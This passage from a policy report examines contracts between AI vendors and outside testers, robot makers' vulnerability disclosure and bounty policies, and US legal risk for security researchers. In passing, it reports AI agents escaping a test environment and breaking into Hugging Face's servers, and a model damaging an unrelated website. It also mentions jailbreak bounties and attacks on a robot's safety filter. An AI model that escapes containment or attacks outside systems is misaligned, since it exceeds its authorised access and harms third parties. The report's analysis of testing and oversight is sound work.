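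OpenAI points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after it had reviewed them. These show that OpenAI approves some publications, but readers can't tell from them how often it refuses, because the public normally doesn't learn of a report that a vendor blocks.

The definition of "Non-Public Models" creates a less obvious problem. It includes "versions and snapshots" that the public cannot use on the planned publication date, and anything a tester discovers with them is confidential. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Findings from an early checkpoint could apparently stay secret even after the finished model goes on sale. If a company cancelled a model because a test went badly, the tester might never be free to say why.

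Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. It lets researchers publish non-commercial work on a publicly available version without approval. Most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

METR obtained better terms for a 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. Each company also received a private report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

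Any company in METR's pilot could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the removals highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for volunteering these limits.

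A fixed delay before publication is easier to justify than a veto over it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before findings are published. This protects users as long as the delay has an end date. Testers may also reasonably withhold some details permanently. In a piece that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding material that would help attackers.

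Readers need enough detail to judge the result, whatever the vendor removes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the resources available and the checks on the results. A robot maker could agree to disclose the same items without revealing how its motors work.

### Ownership, payment and independence

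In OpenAI's excerpt, the tester either keeps the right to use its results for non-commercial purposes only or gets that right back under a licence from OpenAI. A university could probably accept this limit, but a testing company might be unable to reuse its own tests for its next client unless the contract listed the methods it brought to the work.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies.

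Few testers could raise money as METR did, with commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers' funding would still come from the industry, but it would not depend on the company being tested.

A tester who isn't paid by a vendor can still depend on it for access. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of its pilot and smaller judgement calls. A robot tester who wanted to borrow a vendor's next humanoid would face the same pressure. Publishing the terms of the loan would at least let readers take that pressure into account.

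### Liability and termination

The break-in at Irregular shows why the liability clause matters. The mistake was in Irregular's test environment, the model was OpenAI's, and the damaged website was unconnected to either company. A contract between vendor and tester can decide which of them pays, but it cannot stop the website's owner from suing both.

Vendors want the tester to bear the risk, but unlimited liability would drive away small testers or make them too cautious. If testers have to pay for a broken humanoid, they will avoid the trips, shoves and falls that most need testing. The vendor should normally cover damage from tests it has approved, while the tester pays for damage caused by breaking the rules. Insurers can then price the two risks separately.

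Similarly, either side must be able to stop a dangerous test immediately, but stopping it should not give the vendor control of the results. The silent exit in METR's pilot combined the right to stop with control of the results, which was probably necessary to get four competitors to take part. Participation is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate".

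### The OpenAI dismissals

Even with a good contract, testers depend on company staff to explain things to them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile that cooperation can be. It followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

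OpenAI then dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

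Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, and that it concerned how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added.

Wang gave a different reason for her own dismissal, saying that OpenAI had objected to her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for prioritising safety. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of a new model.

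OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. It gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The public evidence does not establish which account is correct, or that OpenAI punished anyone for talking to an evaluator. If Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI dismissed its official contact over how that person had communicated with the evaluator, and gave no written reason. If OpenAI's is correct, clear policies did not prevent a serious breach. Either possibility is a reason to agree in writing beforehand on what staff may tell an evaluator.

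Informal conversations matter because an evaluator can request only the documents it knows about. An engineer may mention in conversation that a log is unreliable or that a test left out the hardest cases. Staff who fear for their jobs are likely to send questions about such problems to the legal department instead. According to the letter, the dismissals were already making colleagues afraid to speak up. That is one side's view of the dispute, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

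The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On 16 November it announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

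Their level of access is more contentious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

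### A term sheet for testing a humanoid

Robot makers could adopt much of this. A reader who knows which four robot companies test Gemini Robotics for Google still doesn't know how long they had the model, which safeguards were on, or whether they may publish a failure. Any vendor that invites outside testing could usefully start by disclosing these facts.

A contract for testing a humanoid robot also needs clauses that one for a language model does not. The emergency stop has to work independently of the robot's software and radio, since the tester may be attacking both. Cutting the power can be unsafe because a robot that balances on two legs will fall over, so during risky tests it should be attached to an overhead frame that can catch it.

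The exclusion zone, which people may not enter while the motors have power, can start from a simple calculation:

r = h + vt + m

Here h is the robot's height with its arms raised, v its top speed, t the time it needs to stop and m a safety margin. For a robot that reaches 2.1 metres, walks at 1.5 metres per second and stops in one second, a one-metre margin gives a radius of 4.6 metres. The calculation does not cover thrown objects and assumes that the stop works, so a physical barrier is better than tape on the floor.

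The term sheet below is for a two-week test of one humanoid at the tester's laboratory. The figures are illustrative, and a lawyer would have to adapt the terms to local law.

| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The tester may attack this robot, its app, its radio links and a separate test copy of the cloud service. The model supplier signs too if its servers are involved. |
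| Access | Ten working days, with a login, software documentation and full logs. The vendor replaces any day lost to a breakdown. |
| Software | The vendor installs no updates during the test and does not watch it remotely. |
| Safeguards | The safety filter stays on whenever the motors have power. Tests without it take place in simulation. |
| Emergency stop | Two people hold independent stops and check them every morning. An overhead frame supports the robot in risky tests. |
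| Exclusion zone | A barrier at 4.6 metres or more. Nobody enters while the motors have power. |
| Incidents | Testing stops after any injury, escape from the zone or contact with an outside system. Each side tells the other within an hour. |
| Staff contact | Named engineers may discuss a written list of topics. The vendor will not penalise them for answering honestly. |
| Confidentiality | Designs stay secret for two years. The tester may always warn authorities, operators or the model supplier of a danger to people. |
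| Publication | The vendor has 14 days to correct facts and identify trade secrets, and 90 days to fix faults. Silence counts as consent. |
| Ownership | Each side keeps its own tools. The tester owns the results, and the vendor may use them free of charge. |
| Payment | A fixed fee, whatever the findings. The published report states the amount. |
| Injury liability | The vendor answers for defects in the robot and the tester for breaches of the site rules. Both carry insurance that covers staff and visitors. |
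| Damage to the robot | The vendor pays if the damage comes from an approved test. |
| Custody | The tester signs for the robot, locks it away overnight and records everyone who handles it. Before returning it, the tester copies its storage as evidence. |
| Termination | Either side may stop the test at once. The tester keeps its data and its right to publish. |

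## What robot makers' disclosure policies and bounties promise

Most testers never negotiate a contract with the vendor. They buy or borrow a robot, find a vulnerability, and then look for the vendor's published disclosure policy, which sets out how to report it and what the vendor promises in return. The vendor alone writes the policy and can change it later. Many policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, usually with conditions.

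Boston Dynamics publishes a single page of rules. Two Chinese humanoid makers have longer policies: AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), released on 4 September, and UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

Makers of other robots face the same problems, and some have published more specific policies. Yarbo's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), in force since 9 May, covers robots that mow lawns and clear snow. KEENON Robotics' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)* (2026) covers service robots and is intended to comply with Australia's rules for smart devices. August Robotics' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025) has the broadest safe harbour of the group. The drone maker DJI and the vacuum-cleaner maker ECOVACS (2024) offer rewards, so their terms show what vendors want from the researchers they pay.

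| Vendor | Scope | Response times | Embargo | Safe harbour | Payment | Rights over the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Products the tester owns, within their terms of use | "Timely" | Until it confirms complete remediation | None stated | None | Any use it sees fit |
| AgiBot | Robots, AI models, apps, cloud | Aims to acknowledge in 5 business days, assess in 10 and report on a fix in 90 days | A "reasonable" time, or as agreed | Yes | Not mentioned | Use limited to handling the report and legal duties |
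| UBTECH | Supported products and services | 5 working days to acknowledge, 30 days to accept, 90-day goal for a fix | Until its advisory, with written consent needed outside the window | None stated | No permanent bounty | Perpetual licence to use it for fixes |
| Yarbo | Supported robots, apps, cloud, but no disassembly | "Timely" | Written approval needed for unpatched details | Yes, for strict compliance | Not mentioned | Kept confidential |
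| August Robotics | Websites, apps, robot software tested in isolation | "Promptly" | At least 120 days | Yes, including accidental breaches | None | Not mentioned |
| KEENON Robotics | Connected robots, apps, cloud | 48 hours to acknowledge, then updates every 14 days | Report first, no set period | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DJI | Supported products, listed sites and apps | 90 or 180 business days for a fix | Written permission, and 30 days after the fix | Conditional permission to test, no promise not to sue | At least CNY 350 (about $50) | Perpetual, irrevocable licence, including to sell |
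| ECOVACS | Its products and services | No deadline | Explicit authorisation needed | None stated | Occasional rewards | Not mentioned in its rating standard |

Unitree opened its Security Response Center on 19 November 2025, three weeks after Laflamme wrote to ask where to report a vulnerability. It also pays testers, and Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports a $5,000 bounty in August 2026. Unitree is not in the table because a payment does not show what the tester had to agree to. Figure and 1X have no easy-to-find disclosure policy, so a tester who managed to get one of their robots might not know where to send a report.

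### What testers may examine

Boston Dynamics asks for vulnerability reports but requires testers to follow the product's terms of use. For Spot, the terms in the sales contract ban teardown and reverse engineering, which is one of the main ways of finding vulnerabilities. A tester who fully complies with the disclosure policy is therefore limited to black-box testing.

In its *Responsible Disclosure* policy, ANYbotics asks for reports about its online services and about any robot "owned and operated by ANYbotics". If a factory buys one of its inspection robots, a weakness in that robot does not clearly fall under the policy. This may be an oversight, since ANYbotics presumably wants to know about such weaknesses too.

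Yarbo's policy covers firmware and embedded systems but excludes physical disassembly, hardware tampering and chip probing. Under the policy, a tester could study a downloaded update or the robot's traffic with the cloud, but could not copy the same firmware from a chip inside the robot. Yarbo does not explain the exclusion, but the reason may be safety, since a robot mower has blades and a large battery.

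Of the eight vendors in the table, only AgiBot names AI models in its scope. It also lists control algorithms and safety control modules, which should cover the kind of safety filter that Bao and colleagues attacked. But it excludes reports "with no demonstrable security impact" and asks testers to describe the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. A ward robot that obeys a visitor and parks across a fire exit endangers people without leaking data or going offline. Under its current wording, AgiBot could accept a report of this behavior as a flaw in an AI model or reject it as having no security impact.

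Most of the vendors also exclude parts that other companies supply. AgiBot excludes third-party services that it does not operate, and Yarbo excludes open-source components, even though they may run inside its machines. ECOVACS gives its lowest rating, "informational", to open-source and third-party vulnerabilities that also affect other companies' devices, though it may assess serious ones separately. These exclusions suit vendors, which may be unable to fix someone else's code, but they serve robot owners less well because an attacker can exploit a weakness regardless of who wrote the code.

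DJI handles third-party components better in its programme guidelines. It normally excludes them but will consider a report if the tester demonstrates a practical attack on DJI's own products or users. A robot maker could apply the same rule to a language model it buys. The model's supplier would still have to fix the model, but the robot maker could limit which of the model's outputs reach the motors.

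Some vendors also restrict who may report. Boston Dynamics bars employees of its affiliates and suppliers from reporting directly and tells them to go through their managers. DJI's terms exclude anyone who works for a company that has been its supplier or partner in the past six months, as well as close relatives of its own staff. These rules prevent insiders from selling a company information they got through their work with it, but they also leave a supplier's engineer with no way to report a problem outside the management chain if a manager ignores it.

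### How long testers must stay silent

ISO/IEC 29147 makes a disclosure timeline optional, and vendors have made very different choices. August Robotics has the clearest rule, asking testers to wait at least 120 days after their first report before disclosure. That period runs even if the company doesn't reply.

KEENON Robotics sets no waiting period between reporting a vulnerability and publishing it. Its safe harbour requires testers to report vulnerabilities "directly to us before disclosing them publicly", so a tester could apparently publish one the day after reporting it. KEENON probably did not intend this, and one day is far too short to fix a weakness that needs a firmware update. The company also commits to a status update at least every 14 days until it resolves the issue. This is unusual, and it lets both sides easily tell when the company has gone silent.

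DJI undertakes to fix vulnerabilities of medium severity or worse within 90 days, but it counts only business days, so the limit is 18 weeks, or 126 calendar days before any public holidays. Low-severity vulnerabilities get 180 business days, or 252 calendar days. The tester must then wait at least 30 more days before publishing. If DJI uses all its time, a vulnerability of medium severity or worse can be published no earlier than 156 days after the report. The tester must also send DJI the full draft of any article or video and wait for written authorisation, for which DJI sets no deadline.

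UBTECH aims to release a patch within 90 days of "initial confirmation". It allows five working days to acknowledge a report and another 30 days to accept it. If the 90 days begin at acceptance, UBTECH can take about 127 days without missing a target. Testers must stay silent until the company has addressed the problem and published an advisory. If a fix takes longer, UBTECH says it will work with the tester to extend the confidentiality period or find an alternative, but it does not say what happens if the tester refuses.

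AgiBot's policy is harder to interpret because its web page contains two versions of the disclosure clause, one directly after the other. In the first, "any public disclosure will be coordinated and agreed between you and us", which could give AgiBot a veto. In the second, AgiBot will coordinate the timing and content "where feasible". In both, AgiBot asks only for a reasonable period before publication. A bilingual copy of AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* contains only the first version. That copy also has a firmer target, to "deliver a resolution" within 90 days, whereas on the web page AgiBot aims to provide "a remediation or mitigation update" in that time, which could merely say that there is no fix yet. AgiBot seems to have added a revised clause without deleting the old one, and a tester would be wise to ask which applies before relying on either.

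Boston Dynamics has the most open-ended rule. Testers may not give details to any third party before the company "can confirm complete remediation of the identified issue (if any)". Complete remediation could mean that the company has released an update, or that every affected robot has installed it. Under the second reading, a tester would have to stay silent for two years if one affected Spot were switched off for that long. The company also does not explain when the duty ends if it decides there was nothing to fix.

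The words "any third party" matter as much as the missing deadline. Read literally, they stop the tester from telling a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a numbering authority other than the vendor's, or the police force that operates the robot. DJI uses similar words. AgiBot, by contrast, expects that a coordinator may become involved and allows the timetable to change if so.

Testers can accept these limits without noticing. Boston Dynamics' list of prohibitions begins "By submitting a report under this program, you agree not to". DJI and ECOVACS also treat submitting a vulnerability as accepting their terms. Whether a court would enforce such an agreement depends on the country, but a careful tester should assume it might. The safest time to negotiate a publication date is before sending the details. A first email could name the product, describe the type of weakness in one line and ask whether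 the vendor accepts a fixed date.

Strict reporting terms, such as a demand for indefinite silence, can give testers a reason not to report weaknesses to the vendor. Someone who publishes a weakness without reporting it has not agreed to those terms, although the terms of sale and the law still apply.

### A shared password and 120 days of silence

Suppose a tester buys a robot, opens it and finds an administrator password in its storage. A friend lets the tester try the password on another robot of the same model, and it works, so the whole fleet probably shares it. The tester sends a full report to the vendor's official address, receives no reply, and after 120 days wants to warn the public.

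A tester who opens a Yarbo robot loses the safe harbour before reporting anything, and one who opens Spot breaks the terms of sale. August Robotics and KEENON both exclude "physical attacks" from scope, which may or may not include dismantling one's own robot. KEENON makes an exception for out-of-scope issues that "lead to a primary vulnerability", and a fleet-wide password should qualify.

These exclusions fail to distinguish how a tester finds a weakness from how an attacker would use it. If an attacker has to dismantle each robot to take control of it, the vendor can reasonably give the problem a low priority. But if the robots share a password, opening one exposes all the others. The ECOVACS rating standard classes attacks that need physical access and a breach of the hardware as informational, but it classes remote control of a device combined with theft of its private data as critical.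 A tester should therefore begin the report with what the password lets an attacker do remotely, and explain later that finding it required opening a robot.

On publication, the policies lead to these results:

- **Boston Dynamics:** The tester may not publish or tell any third party. The company has not confirmed a fix, and the policy contains no date after which its silence stops mattering.
- **AgiBot:** The tester can probably publish. AgiBot has missed its targets for acknowledgement and assessment as well as its 90-day aim, so 120 days looks like a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. The clause about agreeing on any disclosure leaves some doubt.
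- **UBTECH:** The tester may not publish without written consent. The 90 days run from a confirmation that never came, so by ignoring the report UBTECH has prevented its own deadline from starting.
- **Yarbo:** The tester may not publish unpatched details without written approval and keep the safe harbour, which opening the robot has already forfeited.
- **August Robotics:** The tester may publish once the 120 days are over, if dismantling the robot was within the rules.
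- **KEENON Robotics:** The tester may publish, having reported the weakness first. KEENON has by then missed its 48-hour acknowledgement and eight fortnightly updates.
- **DJI:** The tester may not publish, and DJI is not even late with the fix.
- **ECOVACS:** The tester may not discuss the details in any public venue without explicit authorisation, and the company sets no deadline for a fix.

Only three of the eight policies therefore give a tester a reasonable case for publishing in the ordinary situation where a robot maker doesn't answer an email, and all three are somewhat ambiguous.

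A researcher with permission to publish would still have to decide what to include. Publishing the password would expose the whole fleet. A more careful notice would name the affected models, explain that they share a credential, and tell owners how to disconnect or isolate them. This would still help attackers a little by showing them what to look for. After four months of silence, that risk seems acceptable, because owners cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about.

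Vendors could solve most of the problem with one sentence that lets testers publish a set number of days after their first report, unless both sides agree to wait longer. For a robot, 120 days is a defensible default. It is longer than the 90 days AgiBot and UBTECH aim for because firmware for a machine that can fall on people needs careful testing.

### Who can promise not to sue

Four of the eight vendors promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules, but the promises vary in strength. Yarbo protects only research "in strict compliance" with its policy, so a tester could lose all protection over a small mistake. AgiBot asks for "a good-faith effort to comply". It also promises not to support legal action by others, which neither Yarbo nor KEENON mentions.

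August Robotics goes further by covering accidental violations made in good faith. It also treats the research as authorised under anti-hacking laws, promises not to bring claims for bypassing technical locks, and waives any conflicting restrictions in its terms of service. Boston Dynamics could likewise waive the reverse-engineering ban that comes with Spot for security research only, without weakening its protection against competitors.

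UBTECH's text gives testers several of the same instructions as August Robotics', in similar wording and order, so both companies probably adapted the same template. UBTECH's version tells testers not to violate "any laws or agreements" but has no safe harbour promising not to take legal action against them.

Even a generous safe harbour covers only the claims of the vendor that grants it. A home robot might store its recordings on a cloud company's server, send speech to a model supplier and use a separate firm for payments. Each company controls access to its own computers and can bring its own claims. A prosecutor can also bring a case without the vendor's agreement. The vendor's permission is at most useful evidence that a tester was authorised to access the vendor's own systems.

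Yarbo addresses this more carefully than the other vendors in a section called "Third-Party Safe Harbor". The title promises more than Yarbo can deliver, but the section does three useful things:

1. If a report affects a third party whose service is integrated with Yarbo's products, Yarbo may pass on information that does not identify the tester. It must first tell the tester and obtain the third party's written commitment not to sue or contact law enforcement over the report. Naming the tester requires the tester's own written approval.
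2. Yarbo makes clear that it does not authorise tests on third-party systems and will not defend or compensate a tester if another company objects. The tester has to get permission from that company.
3. If a third party or law enforcement does take action against a tester who complied fully, Yarbo will take reasonable steps to confirm that compliance. It will also resist handing over the report, though it warns that a court can order it to.

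The first promise could work well with a cloud host that wants to fix the problem. The host's signature would bind the host, but not its customers or a public prosecutor who learned of the case elsewhere. A large hosting company may also have no reason to sign a letter for a maker of lawn mowers. Yarbo has promised not to share the information without that signature, so the weakness could go unreported and remain open. A tester can avoid this by reporting directly to the host under the host's own policy, or by agreeing that Yarbo may send a warning without waiting for a signature.

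The third promise is modest but valuable, because a letter from a mower's maker confirming that the research followed the rules would help a tester accused of hacking it a lot. August Robotics offers similar help but notes that its policy does not bind independent third parties.

None of the policies explicitly promises to keep a tester's account open or robot working. A vendor could honor its promise not to sue and still lock the tester out of the app, which would be a heavy penalty for some robots. August Robotics comes closest with its waiver, because it would have little basis for closing an account over a rule it had waived.

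### What a bounty pays for

Most of these companies do not offer regular payment. Boston Dynamics and August Robotics pay nothing, and UBTECH has no permanent bounty. ECOVACS says it "may provide special rewards from time to time" and that it is not responsible if the courier loses them, which suggests that some rewards are gifts rather than cash.

DJI guarantees at least CNY 350, or about $50, for each valid vulnerability. According to DJI's *[DBBP25-02] April to July 2025 Bounties Announcement* (2025), ten researchers reported 16 vulnerabilities in those four months and received a little over $1,000 in total. If DJI paid for all 16, the average was a little more than $60, close to the guaranteed minimum.

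These amounts do not cover the cost of testing a robot. DJI expressly disregards a tester's time and hardware costs when it grades a report. Unitree's $5,000 was much larger, but Paganini reports that it followed about three months of work on a $20,000 robot. People who take part in robot bounty programs therefore do so mostly for other reasons, such as professional reputation. Reputation depends on being able to publish, so a tester who accepts a bounty that requires silence can lose more than the payment is worth.

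DJI asks for a lot in return. Testers give the company, its affiliates and its customers a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use, sell, publish and "otherwise exploit" any vulnerability they submit. Testers who break the terms must compensate DJI if the breach leads to claims by others, and DJI can also take back the bounty and demand full compensation for its losses. UBTECH's licence is also perpetual, but it lets the company use reports only to address vulnerabilities in its own products and services, which is all the permission a vendor needs to fix them.

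DJI's programme guidelines also restrict how testers describe a vulnerability, prohibiting them from exaggerating its impact or "intentionally inciting user panic". Exaggeration does harm, and vendors have some reason to worry about it. But DJI would judge whether a warning was exaggerated, and even a truthful account of how a stranger could watch people through a household robot's camera is likely to alarm users.

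Some of DJI's rules are more helpful to testers. Testers have seven days to appeal a severity grade or payment to an internal committee. DJI also rejects reports that are only unverified AI output, and suspends an account for 90 days after three such reports or other plainly invalid ones. AI tools make plausible reports easy to produce, so this rule may help genuine reports get an answer sooner.

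### DJI in 2017 and 2026

DJI set up its bounty programme in August 2017 and within months was in a public dispute with Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher who had found that the company had exposed private keys and cloud credentials in public code on GitHub. DJI offered him $30,000, but he turned it down after a long negotiation over the terms. In an essay that November, he objected that the agreement would limit what he could say without adequately protecting him from legal action. DJI replied that it had asked only for standard terms, which protected confidential data and gave it time to fix a vulnerability before publication.

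DJI had a legitimate interest in keeping customers' data private and in repairing the damage first. But Finisterre had little reason to sign away his freedom to speak to a company that would not clearly give up its right to sue him. He had also done the work before seeing the final terms, so he could not consider them when deciding whether to start.

In 2026 DJI paid $30,000 to a researcher who had reported weaknesses that exposed other people's DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaners. The company deserves some credit for this, because the findings had already appeared in the press and its rules would have let it refuse to pay for that reason. The payment was almost 30 times what its whole bounty programme had paid out between April and July 2025.

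DJI has not resolved all of Finisterre's objections, even though the sums match. A tester can now read the terms before starting, and DJI authorises research that stays within them. But DJI still requires written permission to publish, makes no general promise not to sue, and reserves the right to take legal action over unauthorised access to its data. The 2026 payment was more generous than DJI's contract required, but testers cannot count on such generosity because the company decides whether to offer it only after the work is done.

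### Bounties for AI flaws

Robot makers' policies barely recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, but some AI companies pay for them. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer a set of ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Google excluded jailbreaks from the bounty it launched for its AI products that October, and asked users to report them through the products instead.

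Secrecy is easier to justify for OpenAI's bounty than for most of DJI's rules, because the model's answers could help someone make a weapon. But the agreement covered all findings, so it raised the same problem as OpenAI's contracts with testers when a flaw also affects another company's model. A narrower agreement could keep the dangerous answers secret permanently while letting testers privately tell other affected vendors about the flaw.

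OpenAI keeps more freedom when it is the one reporting. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how the company reports vulnerabilities it finds in other companies' software, and the company generally stays out of their bug bounties. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, OpenAI also reserves the right to disclose a vulnerability when it decides that doing so is in the public interest. A tester who found a fleet-wide password and heard nothing for four months would want that right, but none of the eight robot makers expressly grants it.

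## Legal risk and safe harbour for testers

A vendor's promise not to sue covers only its own claims. Testing a single robot can still lead to claims by other companies or by people the robot has recorded, and sometimes to prosecution.

| Claim | Typical act | Who can bring it | What the vendor can waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Logging in to a server or to someone else's robot | The computer's owner, prosecutors | Its claims over its own computers |
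| Breaking technical locks | Decrypting firmware | The copyright owner, sometimes prosecutors | Its claims over code it owns |
| Breach of contract | Reverse engineering a robot despite a ban | The other party to the contract | Any term it wrote |
| Misuse of trade secrets | Publishing a confidential design | The secret's owner, sometimes prosecutors | Its claims over its own secrets |
| Breach of privacy | Copying recordings of bystanders | The people recorded, regulators | Nothing that belongs to them |

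### What a vendor can and cannot waive

Contract claims are the easiest to waive. GitHub, the code-hosting company, gives researchers in its bug bounty a limited exemption from its site policies. It also promises not to take legal action or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations.

A ban on reverse engineering is also easier to enforce in some countries than in others. American courts have often enforced such bans. In the EU, the Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program works, and voids any contract term that forbids this. The right to decompile code is narrower, and mainly covers making programs work together and correcting errors. The ban that comes with Spot would therefore probably be harder to enforce against a buyer in Belgium than against one in the United States.

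The contract matters for trade secrets too. American federal law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. EU law allows people to take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. A vendor can waive claims only over its own secrets, and a robot may also contain a chip maker's secrets.

Privacy claims are the hardest to settle in advance. A second-hand robot may hold recordings of the previous owner's family, who have not agreed to the testing. *Safe Harbor*, published by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, notes that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach. If a tester sees other customers' data, even a vendor that welcomes the research may have to consider whether a breach has occurred. HackerOne suggests that a clear statement authorising such work may help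 to distinguish it from a breach.

### Unauthorised access in the United States

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. Prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue, usually only if they have losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The ruling helps testers whose only fault is breaking a vendor's terms of use, but not anyone who gets into another customer's account.

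On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department changed its charging policy, partly in response to that ruling, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* tells federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, testers must:

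- access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability
- work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public
- use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services, or its users, safer

Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Finding a weakness in order to extort the owner is not good faith, even if the finder calls it research. Prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to bring charges against the section's advice.

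The policy offers limited protection. Krebs on Security (2022) reported legal experts' warnings that it is not a defence in court and does not stop civil suits. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own hacking laws, and a later administration could rewrite it without Congress. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) adds that the available evidence must show that the defendant intended good-faith research. Testers should therefore write down their plan before they start and keep dated notes of what they did and when they stopped.

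The definition covers security flaws and vulnerabilities, so it is unclear whether it includes AI flaws. A robot that obeys an unauthorised visitor arguably has a security flaw. A robot that mistakes a glass door for an open passage is harder to describe that way, although either could hurt someone.

### Breaking a lock on your own robot

Owning a robot does not give the buyer a right to decrypt its software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works, including firmware. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights.

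One of these exemptions covers good-faith security research. *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (Federal Register, 2024), which contains the current text, defines such research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department's policy. The tester must work on a lawfully acquired device or have authorisation from the computer's owner or operator. The testing environment must be designed to avoid harm, and nobody may use or keep the results in a way that aids copyright infringement.

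The exemption also contains the word "solely," so the reason for breaking a robot's lock matters. A tester who breaks the lock on a G1's movement controls to look for weaknesses can probably rely on the exemption, but an owner who breaks it to get features that Unitree sells separately cannot.

It is less clear how the security exemption applies to rented robots. It refers only to a "lawfully acquired" device, whereas the exemption for vehicle data expressly mentions people who lease a vehicle. A hospital that leases a robot might do better to rely on the security exemption's other condition, since as the robot's operator it could authorise a tester. That reading seems sound, but the hospital would still breach its lease if the lease bans reverse engineering.

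The exemption has two large gaps. It gives no protection under other laws, including the CFAA, which the rule names explicitly. It also covers only the act of bypassing a digital lock. A separate part of section 1201 bans distributing tools made mainly for that purpose, and the exemptions granted every three years do not lift that ban.

### The 2024 request for AI research

Researchers asked for a wider exemption in the 2024 round. They wanted to study whether generative AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, and feared that bypassing the systems' safeguards would violate section 1201. The Register recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian agreed.

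The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the reasons. The Register first narrowed the request to AI systems that people use as an online service, and then concluded that the law probably did not prohibit the research in the first place:

- **New accounts:** A banned researcher who opens another account logs in with valid credentials and breaks no lock.
- **Rate limits:** These restrict how quickly a user can send requests, and researchers can simply slow down.
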